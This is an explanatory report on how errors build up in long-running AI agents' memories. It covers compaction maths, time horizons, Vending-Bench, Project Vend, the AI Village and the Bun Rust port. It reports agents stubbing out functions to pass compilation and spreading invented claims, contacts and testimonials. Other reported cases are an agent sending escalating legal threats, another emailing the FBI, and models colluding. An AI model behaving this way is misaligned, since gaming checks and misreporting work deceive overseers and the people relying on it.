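Chen and colleagues planted the falsehoods and asked the same question 150 times, so their results don't show how often agents' memories go wrong in real use. An invented figure is also easier to corrupt than a familiar fact. When all eight retrieved entries were false, models repeated the error 71% of the time for the real capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. The shop's facts are like the invented figure, because no model learned in training whether Alder is still trading.

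The work is a single preprint, and its authors graded 87 of their own claims and marked 37 as withdrawn, failed, undecidable or otherwise limited. They first found a near-perfect link between how often a model copied errors early on and how often its runs ended badly, but it weakened sharply when they increased the runs per model from three to 44.

Their store also never deletes anything, so at least one true entry always survives. With 90% of the entries false, four models answered correctly only 13% to 23% of the time on a single try, but they gave the right answer at least once in eight tries for 63% to 75% of the questions. An agent could notice that its answers disagree by asking itself the same question several times. Many real systems overwrite or compact entries, which can remove a false entry or erase the last true one, so their results could be quite different.

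Random retrieval matters just as much, because most real systems instead rank entries by similarity to the query. When Chen and colleagues switched to ranking with a standard embedding model, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% if one entry in ten was false at the start, but rose from 93% to 100% if nine in ten were. In a preliminary check, the ranked search returned the same eight entries at every step, so new answers were never retrieved. The ranking also couldn't favour true entries, because a wrong price matches the question as well as the right one does.

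## Do small errors have to accumulate?

Most of the experiments described so far involve one compaction or a handful, while the shop's agent compacts its history 40 times. Simple arithmetic suggests that little of its early record would last. If an item survives each compaction with probability s, it survives n of them with probability

sⁿ

With s at 0.95, an item from the first day has about a 13% chance of surviving all 40 compactions. With s at 0.99, the chance is about 67%. A 90% chance would require s to be about 0.997, or about one loss per 380 compactions. The odds are worse if the agent needs several items together. The chance that Alder's quote, the warning about Birch and the owner's rule all survive is about 30% with s at 0.99 and 0.2% with s at 0.95.

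### LeCun's argument about tokens

Yann LeCun made the best-known argument of this kind while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A language model writes an answer one token at a time. On a slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun let e stand for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

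(1 − e)ⁿ

This is the survival formula with 1 − e in place of s. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with an error rate of 1% per token, an answer has a 50% chance of being correct after about 70 tokens. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 50% after about 700 tokens. Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes real systems, because it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from them.

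LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview with Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman suggested that models might drift back towards the truth because it is well represented in their training data. LeCun disagreed, arguing that training can cover only a tiny fraction of the questions a model might receive.

Miranda proposes a rival model in which the system is either on track or off track and, when off track, has some chance of recovering at each step. A program that checks the output can provide that chance. For example, if a proof checker rejects a bad line, the system can write another. Miranda suggests testing which model better predicts how success falls with length, but reports no results.

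### The half-life of a task

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025). He used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly technical, and recorded how long people took to do them. Ord found that a constant hazard rate explained the results reasonably well. On this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need.

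Success then falls exponentially with task length, so each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work 25% of the time, because doubling the length squares the probability of success. Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

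The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People did not fit the model as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the curve may reflect the mixture of stronger and weaker people in the sample.

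*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published by Ord in February 2026, withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard after a re-analysis of METR's data. The re-analysis used a curve with an extra parameter, k. The hazard stays constant during a task when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37.

To see the difference, take a task that the agent completes half the time. On a task x times as long, its probability of success is

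0.5^(xᵏ)

| Task length compared with the 50% length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With a falling hazard, agents are more likely to complete very long tasks than Ord first estimated, and more likely to fail short ones. An agent with a 6% success rate is still unreliable, though. The estimates at both extremes are uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k. Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

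A k below 1 does not show that agents recover from errors. METR's data come from separate tasks of different lengths, so they don't track how the hazard changes within a single long run. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging them produces a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within each task, because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easier kind. The same effect occurs when a record contains some items that are easier to keep than others.

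### Items at unequal risk

Suppose half the items in the shop's summary survive every compaction, and the other half survive each one with probability 0.9. The average survival rate per compaction is 95%, but after 40 compactions about 51% of the items remain, compared with 13% if every item had faced the average risk. When items face different risks, using their average s in the survival formula underestimates how much of the record will last.

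Some items are at less risk than others because the agent and its harness restate them in every cycle. OpenClaw copies the user's task into each summary. The shop's agent mentions Alder whenever it orders mugs, so the compactor finds Alder's price in the new history as well as in the old summary. Nobody mentions Birch for weeks, so the warning about Birch is only in the old summary, and the compactor may drop it to make room for newer details. The half of the record that survives is likely to be the half the agent uses daily, so when a rare but serious decision comes up, the record looks more complete than it is.

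The survival formula also gives the chance of keeping several items together only if their losses are independent. If each item independently has a 1% chance of being lost at each compaction, a shop with 100 items will usually have 60 to 75 of them left after 40 compactions. If instead each compaction has a 1% chance of erasing the whole record, the average share surviving is still 67%, but two-thirds of shops lose nothing and one-third lose everything. The chance of keeping all three of the shop's important items rises from 30% to 67%. The context collapse that Zhang and colleagues described is closer to this second pattern, and nobody could have predicted it from an average loss rate.

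A compactor can also lose the same item repeatedly, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In Chen's experiments, DeepSeek's summaries lost rules far more often than GLM's. If DeepSeek compacted the shop's history and the owner restated the $500 rule in week three, the next summary might well omit it again. Likewise, a rule that has survived ten of GLM's summaries is probably a kind that GLM keeps, so it is more likely than the average item to survive the eleventh.

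### Adding repair

The survival formula treats every loss as permanent, but an agent can sometimes restore a missing item or correct a wrong one. If the summary omits Alder's price, for example, the agent can read the price list again. Such repairs require information from outside the summary, such as external state, an archived transcript or a message from the owner.

The calculation changes once repair is possible. Let g be the chance per cycle that a correct item goes wrong, counting a missing item as wrong. Let r be the repair rate, the chance per cycle that a wrong item becomes correct. If a share w of the items is wrong now, the expected share after the next cycle is

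w(1 − r) + (1 − w)g

The first term is the wrong items that nobody repairs, and the second is the correct items that go wrong. The share stops changing when repairs balance new errors, so that wr = (1 − w)g. Solving for w gives the long-run wrong share:

w = g / (g + r)

With g at 0.05, a repair rate of 0.20 leaves 20% of the record wrong, and a repair rate of 0.01 leaves 83% wrong. A record that starts out fully correct approaches this level gradually. After n cycles its expected wrong share is

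[g / (g + r)] × [1 − (1 − g − r)ⁿ]

When r is zero, this becomes the survival formula, 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. The table shows the results for g = 0.05.

| Repair rate per cycle | Wrong after 5 cycles | After 10 | After 40 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 38% | 76% | 83% |
| 0 | 23% | 40% | 87% | 100% |

After five cycles, the record with no repair is only eight points worse than the record with frequent repair, but after 40 cycles it is 67 points worse. A test with only a few compactions, such as Min and Chen's study of OpenClaw, therefore gives little evidence of whether an agent's errors will keep accumulating.

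An item can still go wrong when the long-run share of errors is low. With g at 0.05, an item has an 87% chance of going wrong at least once in 40 cycles, whatever the repair rate. Repair only shortens each lapse, to an average of five cycles when r is 0.20 and 100 when r is 0.01. A few days with the wrong figure for Alder's price might cost the shop a few dollars, but if the $500 rule is missing for a few days, the agent could consider a $6,000 order during that time.

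Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, prove a related bound. Their memory system keeps at most four past runs for each task instead of an ever-growing log. If a sound slot in such a memory becomes erroneous with probability at most γ per step, and an erroneous one recovers with probability at least λ, the long-run erroneous share is at most

γ / (γ + λ)

With the figures used above (0.05 and 0.20), fewer than one slot in four would be erroneous on average. The bound holds only if λ is above zero, and Yang and colleagues did not measure either probability. They say that measuring the probabilities would require labels for each slot's causal effect, for instance from paired runs with and without the slot.

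Yang and colleagues also identify a reason why feedback may fail to repair a memory. When a task succeeds, many learning systems raise the score of every entry that the agent retrieved for it. If the shop has a good week, the false note that Alder has closed would have its score raised along with the useful notes. Yang and colleagues tested this by making 10% of the starting entries noise. Over ten rounds, an earlier system called MemRL raised the scores of the noisy entries an average of 3.7 times when they didn't deserve it. When MemRL tried rarely used entries more often, this average rose to 7.2 and success fell slightly, from 79.2% to 78.4%, so using entries more often doesn't guarantee that the bad ones get corrected. RoMeRL averaged 2.4 undeserved increases and reached 82.0% success.

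Some systems routinely repair their stored state. *Darwinian Memory* (Mi, Feng et al., 2026) describes a phone-operating agent that stores procedures for small subtasks, such as a sequence of taps in an app. Each failed check lowers a procedure's score, and the system deletes low-scoring procedures when the store fills up. The agent also occasionally ignores a stored procedure and works out the subtask from scratch. If the new attempt succeeds in fewer steps, it replaces the stored procedure.

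The shop's agent could test its notes in the same way by occasionally emailing Alder, despite its note that Alder has closed. If it did this at random on one day in 20, the average wait for a test would be 20 days, and the repair rate for that note could not exceed 0.05 per day. Random testing suits cheap, reversible actions. Paying Birch again to see whether the mugs arrive would be a poor test, and so would ignoring the owner's spending rule.

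### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a long chain of steps can stay correct even when a model makes errors at a steady rate. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

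Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. The call receives a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has come back a set number of times more than any other. It then passes that move and position to the next call.

Let p be the probability that a single answer is correct and L the lead required to win. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with each other, the vote picks the correct answer with probability

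pᴸ / (pᴸ + (1 − p)ᴸ)

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong and MAKER accepts its first answer each time, the chance of a perfect solution is effectively zero. If MAKER instead requires the winning answer to lead by two votes, the chance rises to 35%, and with a lead of three, to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task with many more steps needs only a few more votes per step.

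Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle once with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and a lead of three. The system solved it without an error. The model only had to follow a strategy that the researchers supplied, so the result does not show whether the system could have devised it.

Voting corrects errors only if the model does not keep making the same one. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. In the main run, however, errors clustered on certain moves. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted and asks again.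 Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER's result matters for compaction because its entire stored state is the position of the disks, and the system rewrote that state more than a million times without losing or misplacing a disk. This worked because the position is short, contains everything later steps need and has exactly one correct value after each move. Two calls that agree on the position check each other, so the vote can replace an outside checker.

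A summary of the shop's business has none of these properties. Three summaries of the same week would differ in wording, so MAKER's exact comparison would almost never find a winner. Software could compare them item by item, but if the compactor tends to leave out spending rules, all three would probably omit the $500 rule and voting would not catch the omission. MAKER can also discard a bad answer before acting on it, but the shop can't undo a payment that has already reached Birch. Voting would work better on narrow questions with one right answer, such as what price Alder quoted in a particular email.

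*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly cites MAKER as a large-scale example of its mathematical model's prediction that dividing a task and cross-checking the parts can reduce errors to a very low floor. The model assumes that each check is sound, so it does not cover debates in which agents criticise one another's answers, where an agent can be persuasive but wrong.

Splitting a task without checking the parts can lower the chance of completing it. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if an agent's hazard falls as it works, each fresh agent starts again at the high early rate. If one agent completes a task half the time, with k at 0.6, ten fresh agents each doing a tenth of it would each succeed 84% of the time, but all ten would succeed only about 18% of the time. If software could tell whether each part was correct and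 allow up to three independent attempts, the chance that all ten succeeded would rise to about 96%. If the hazard doesn't fall within a run, and only appears to because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, a fresh agent would face no extra risk.

### When errors level off

Dividing the top and bottom of g / (g + r) by g gives

1 / (1 + r/g)

The long-run wrong share therefore depends only on the ratio of repair to error. The record settles at 20% wrong if repairs are four times as likely as errors, 50% if they are equally likely, and 83% if repairs are a fifth as likely. Halving the error rate lowers the long-run wrong share as much as doubling the repair rate. The sum g + r determines how quickly the record approaches that share.

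Nobody has measured g and r for an agent that runs for weeks, but earlier experiments give a rough idea of the extremes. At one extreme, agents in Chen's tests had no chance to recover a lost rule, and violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. If agents broke the rule only when the summary had lost it, the rule survived each round with a probability of at most about 0.68. At that rate, almost no rules would survive 40 rounds, although ordinary compaction should lose less because its summaries are longer.

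At the other extreme, frequent compaction only slightly reduced the accuracy of Belcak and colleagues' agents on tasks where the agents could often inspect their earlier work. Repairing errors probably explains part of the difference. An agent also needs less of its old record as it finishes parts of the job, so some losses do no damage.

Without a way to check, the repair rate seems to be low. At most a fifth of the distortions that Jiang and colleagues planted in a memory system disappeared over a whole conversation, so the rate per cycle would be even lower. The formula also assumes that r stays fixed, but in the false-share model, repair becomes less likely as false entries fill the store.

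In the shop example, each item has its own ratio. The agent sees Alder's price every time it orders, so an error in it might last only a few days. The agent might recover a lost warning about Birch only if it searched its old emails. The repair rate for the $500 rule depends on how often the owner repeats it, unless the agent rereads the first day's chat. Pinning the rule instead brings g close to zero.

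## What happens when agents run for days or weeks?

Researchers and companies have published accounts of agents they ran for days or weeks. These runs were less controlled than the experiments described so far, because memory, tools and human help differed between runs and sometimes changed partway through. Even so, the accounts give some idea of what an agent's record looks like after long use and what keeps the agent working on the right task.

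### A simulated vending machine

The test closest to the mug shop is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. Nine models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It found suppliers, ordered stock by email and told a second agent, which stood in for a worker on site, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales.

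At every step, the agent saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and the harness dropped anything older without summarising it. To compensate, the agent could keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a searchable store that ranked entries by cosine similarity. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time, and the longest covered 222 simulated days.

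Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that broke down.

Most breakdowns began when the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. After each order, it received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it told the second agent to stock the machine, but the goods arrived later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. The agent only needed to check again in the afternoon. In Sonnet's shortest run, it instead announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued to be charged, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime.

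In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku made an error that reinforced itself. Haiku checked its stock once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with growing legal threats, and after 77 days of fees it was demanding $30,926.50. The goods had arrived long before, and Haiku would have found them if it had checked its inventory again. It didn't check, and each email added another copy of the accusation to its history.

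Agents rarely recovered. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that its products had arrived, and made some sales.

### Did a full window cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the average day its history reached the 30,000-token limit.

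| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and the paper's abstract suggests that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. The data support the narrower claim that ever-longer input cannot explain why Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, since the input stops growing once the window is full. But the agent also starts to lose its history at that point, and seven of the nine models stopped selling afterward, as we would expect if the lost history mattered.

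The low correlation also depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. Even the higher figure wouldn't prove that lost history caused the failures, because an agent that sends few messages per simulated day will start losing history later and fail later, whatever causes the failure.

The transcripts are better evidence. The email that agents misread was usually a few days old, so it was probably still in the context window and the first mistake was a misjudgement. Notes seem to have mattered little. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day in its scratchpad but never reread the summaries. In its best run, it checked its cash balance every day and asked the second agent what was in the machine, so it worked largely from external state.

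These models are now old, and Andon Labs has released a harder version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, with results averaged over five runs per model. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, the harness trims the history at 69,000 tokens, and the agent can write notes and set itself reminders.

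In a variant from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about five times Sonnet's 2025 result, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the rules, length and competition also changed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, points out that a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

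### A real shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a checkout tablet. They called the agent Claudius. The first phase of the experiment, Project Vend, lasted a month, according to Noor Al-Sibai of Futurism. Claudius kept notes, including its balances and expected cash flow. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

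The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave out discounts freely. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This could be an omission, if the decision was no longer in Claudius's notes or recent history. But Claudius might also have seen the decision and still given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, and also lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase. Anthropic's account doesn't include the notes Claudius was using when it offered the next discount, so either explanation is possible.

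On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. It then claimed that it was a person and would make deliveries in a blue blazer. The next day, its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this story to staff and went back to normal work, so the false entry seems to have helped end the episode. Anthropic does not know what caused it.

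Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran it over several months. Claudius gained software for tracking customers and orders, a way to set reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

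Some of these changes moved information out of the agent's notes and into external state. In the first phase, Claudius had to remember or look up what a cube cost before pricing it, while in the second the inventory listed the cost. But the model, tools and prompts all changed too, and Anthropic says staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so we can't tell from the results how much the better records helped.

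Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents sharing the same underlying model, and therefore the same blind spots.

The remaining failures were mostly errors of judgement. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. People caught these mistakes, and a human had to approve every purchase because the agent could not pay suppliers itself. Anthropic says the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

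### The AI Village

The AI Village has run for longer than any of these shops. Its organiser, AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do, gives agents from several companies a computer each, internet access, memory files and a shared chat, and sets them a series of goals. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer from its start with four agents. The project had reached day 419 by late May 2026. The agents do not work around the clock, though. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* puts the running time of the 16 models tried so far at dozens to hundreds of hours each.

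The organisers publish the agents' memories and some of their reasoning, so outsiders can sometimes see where a false claim began. During a project to reduce poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent rejections to both Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails to other organisations, until Opus wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

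Opus's memory held both Sonnet's claim and a note of the rejection, and the harness included that memory in every prompt. Opus therefore had the right entry in view but used the wrong one, so the failure was neither an omission nor a retrieval miss. The organisers then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. The emails stopped, but that doesn't show that the agents corrected their notes. Most of the roughly 300 emails had never arrived because the agents had also invented the addresses.

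Some false claims did not originate in a bad note. When the agents later promoted a word game to journalists, most were accurate at first but began inventing users and testimonials after about five to ten emails. Tekofsky found no earlier false claim that could have misled them.

Another false belief spread while the agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 model, which was responsible for finding a venue, made up a budget, a phone and a list of contacts. The other agents tended to believe such claims and write them into their memories, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says the contact list, supposedly of 93 people, misled every agent and wasted more than eight hours. The search for a venue ended on about day 20, when the organisers told the agents to choose a park.

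Tekofsky suggests that compaction led o3 to treat details it had invented as real. When asked to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and made up a placeholder name and password. If a later rewrite of its memory kept the name but dropped the remark that it was made up, this distortion would lead o3 to treat the name as real. Tekofsky found that o3 did this far more often than other models, but gives no counts.

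Agents corrected at least one false claim without human help. After o3 reported that a public vote had gone its way, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose to check the votes, which were stored outside o3's memory, and found that 9 of 13 were against o3. o3 then gave up the leadership it had been defending.

Newer models have done better. AI Digest reports that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Sonnet 3.7, completing 18 exhibits for an online museum against Sonnet's 8, partly because it was more reliable. In May 2026, the organisers asked the agents to improve their own memories. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), the agents independently settled on similar designs, with notes arranged in tiers and small programs as safeguards. The agents also found that a limit of 7,500 characters applied when they had to shorten their memory. This is roughly 1,900 tokens, less than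 half the length of an OpenClaw summary.

Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) covers a shorter, similarly open-ended run. Three agents on the chat service Discord worked through 335 sessions in 22 days and made 707 edits to their text files, 71 of them to the main memory file. These counts don't measure how many of the entries in those files were true.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Long runs have gone best in software. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was written in 535,496 lines of the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who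 knew the code would have needed a year.

No single agent had to remember the project. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions in a guide, PORTING.md. A second file listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Agents checked both files for conflicts, and Sumner also read them.

The agents then translated 1,448 files, starting with a trial of three. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows. In the examples Sumner gives, they saw only the changed code and none of the writer's reasoning, so they could not pick up the writer's mistaken beliefs from a shared history.

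The first full draft of Bun's Rust rewrite took about two days, and none of it worked, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Compiler errors then became the list of remaining work. There were about 16,000, which the harness saved to a file and divided among the agents. Once the code compiled, failing tests became the list. Bun's tests, which make more than a million separate checks, are in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

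Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when the agents went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code used commands that disrupted one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins after being told to make the code compile. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

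The port had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One resembles the agents' memory failures. In a section of the new code, an agent set the storage block size to 64 as a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one, but none did. This lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The note was accurate and remained in the code, but nothing prompted an agent to act on it, and no test caught the error.

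Sumner discloses at the start of his account that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Others can check parts of the account. Willison (2026) found the unreleased Rust version inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days*, critics objected to more than 13,000 uses of "unsafe", a keyword that lets Rust code bypass some compiler checks, compared with 73 in a similar project. Sumner replies that Bun depends on libraries written in C and C++, which Rust cannot check.

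BestHub also lists a two-week port of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, and Cloudflare's one-week rewrite of core parts of the web framework Next.js. Both projects, like Bun's, reproduced existing software. Agents can look at the old version to see what the new one should do, so they need to remember much less than when designing something new.

### What a time horizon measures

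A year's work for three engineers seems far beyond any published estimate of what AI agents can do. The most commonly cited estimates are METR's time horizons, which the half-life argument also used. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model should complete half the time. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, then fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%.

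A time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. METR also counts only work that cannot easily be split, so it treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times. Much of the work of porting Bun's 1,448 files could be split this way, but making the files work together could not.

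The tasks are also self-contained, so an agent doesn't need to know anything from earlier weeks. In the mug shop, each job would take a person a few minutes, but the agent needs to know what happened with Birch a month ago. A model with a 16-hour horizon could still forget the $500 rule in its first week.

The average can also be a poor guide to single tasks. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary by type of work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

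On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR needs tasks that the best models fail to see where their success rate drops, and it is running out of such tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, Understanding AI reported. Results have also become more sensitive to how METR fits the curve. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

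### What carried the work forward

| Case | Length | Where the state was | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Up to 222 simulated days | Last 30,000 tokens, three note stores, stock and bank balance | None during a run | High average for the best model, but every model had breakdowns |
| Project Vend, phase one | One month | Notes, recent history, checkout system | Restocking, corrections from customers | Lost money |
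| Project Vend, phase two | Several months | Customer and stock records, reminders, set procedures | Approval of purchases, restocking, rescue from bad deals | Few loss-making weeks |
| AI Village | Over 400 days, with changing goals | Memory in every prompt, shared chat, online documents | Organisers set goals and stepped in | Some goals met, false claims spread between agents |
| Bun port | 11 days | Old code, written guides, repository, error lists, tests | One engineer watching and changing instructions | In use, with 19 known regressions |

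The runs that went well kept more of their state outside the agents' notes, but external state did not help unless something made the agents look at it. Haiku could have checked its inventory on any of the 77 days. Sonnet 4.5 could have reread Heifer's email, which was still in its inbox. In the Bun port, the compiler and the tests ran whether or not an agent doubted its work, and their results became the next agent's task. Requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price worked similarly. In the earlier formula, routine checks like these raise the repair rate.

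Human supervisors corrected shared ways of working more broadly than any agent in these accounts did. Tests showed Sumner that code was wrong, but he recognised that agents were writing empty functions to satisfy the compiler, and he changed the instructions for all of them. The Village's organisers did something similar when they stopped the emails. Nobody ran the Bun port without Sumner, so it is unknown how it would have gone without him.

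### Faults in the record and faults of judgement

Some failures clearly involved the stored state. The invented contact list entered other agents' memories and affected hours of their work. The note about Bun's temporary block size was correct, but no later step acted on it. Haiku's accusation began with a hasty inference and lasted because it kept reappearing in the agent's own history.

Others were mistakes of judgement that better memory would not have prevented. Claudius had the information it needed when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, but it didn't make the sale. The onion contract failed because of a point of law that had never been in the agent's notes.

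The Heifer claim falls between the two. Sonnet 4.5 showed poor judgement in misreading an email in front of it, and the misreading then spread to the other agents through the shared chat and memory. Opus 4.1 had the correct information and the false claim side by side. A model that handles contradictions better might have caught the error with no change to its memory. Qwen3-14B, for example, chose the newer of two conflicting facts more often than a smaller model did.

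The published reports don't establish whether the stored record caused several of these failures, including the return of Claudius's discounts and the invented payment account. Claudius might have made up the account once and then copied it from its notes, or made it up again each time. To find out, researchers would need the exact text the model received when it made the mistake. They could then correct the record and rerun the model from the same point, as Min and colleagues did in simulated apps. None of these reports describes such a test on a run lasting weeks.

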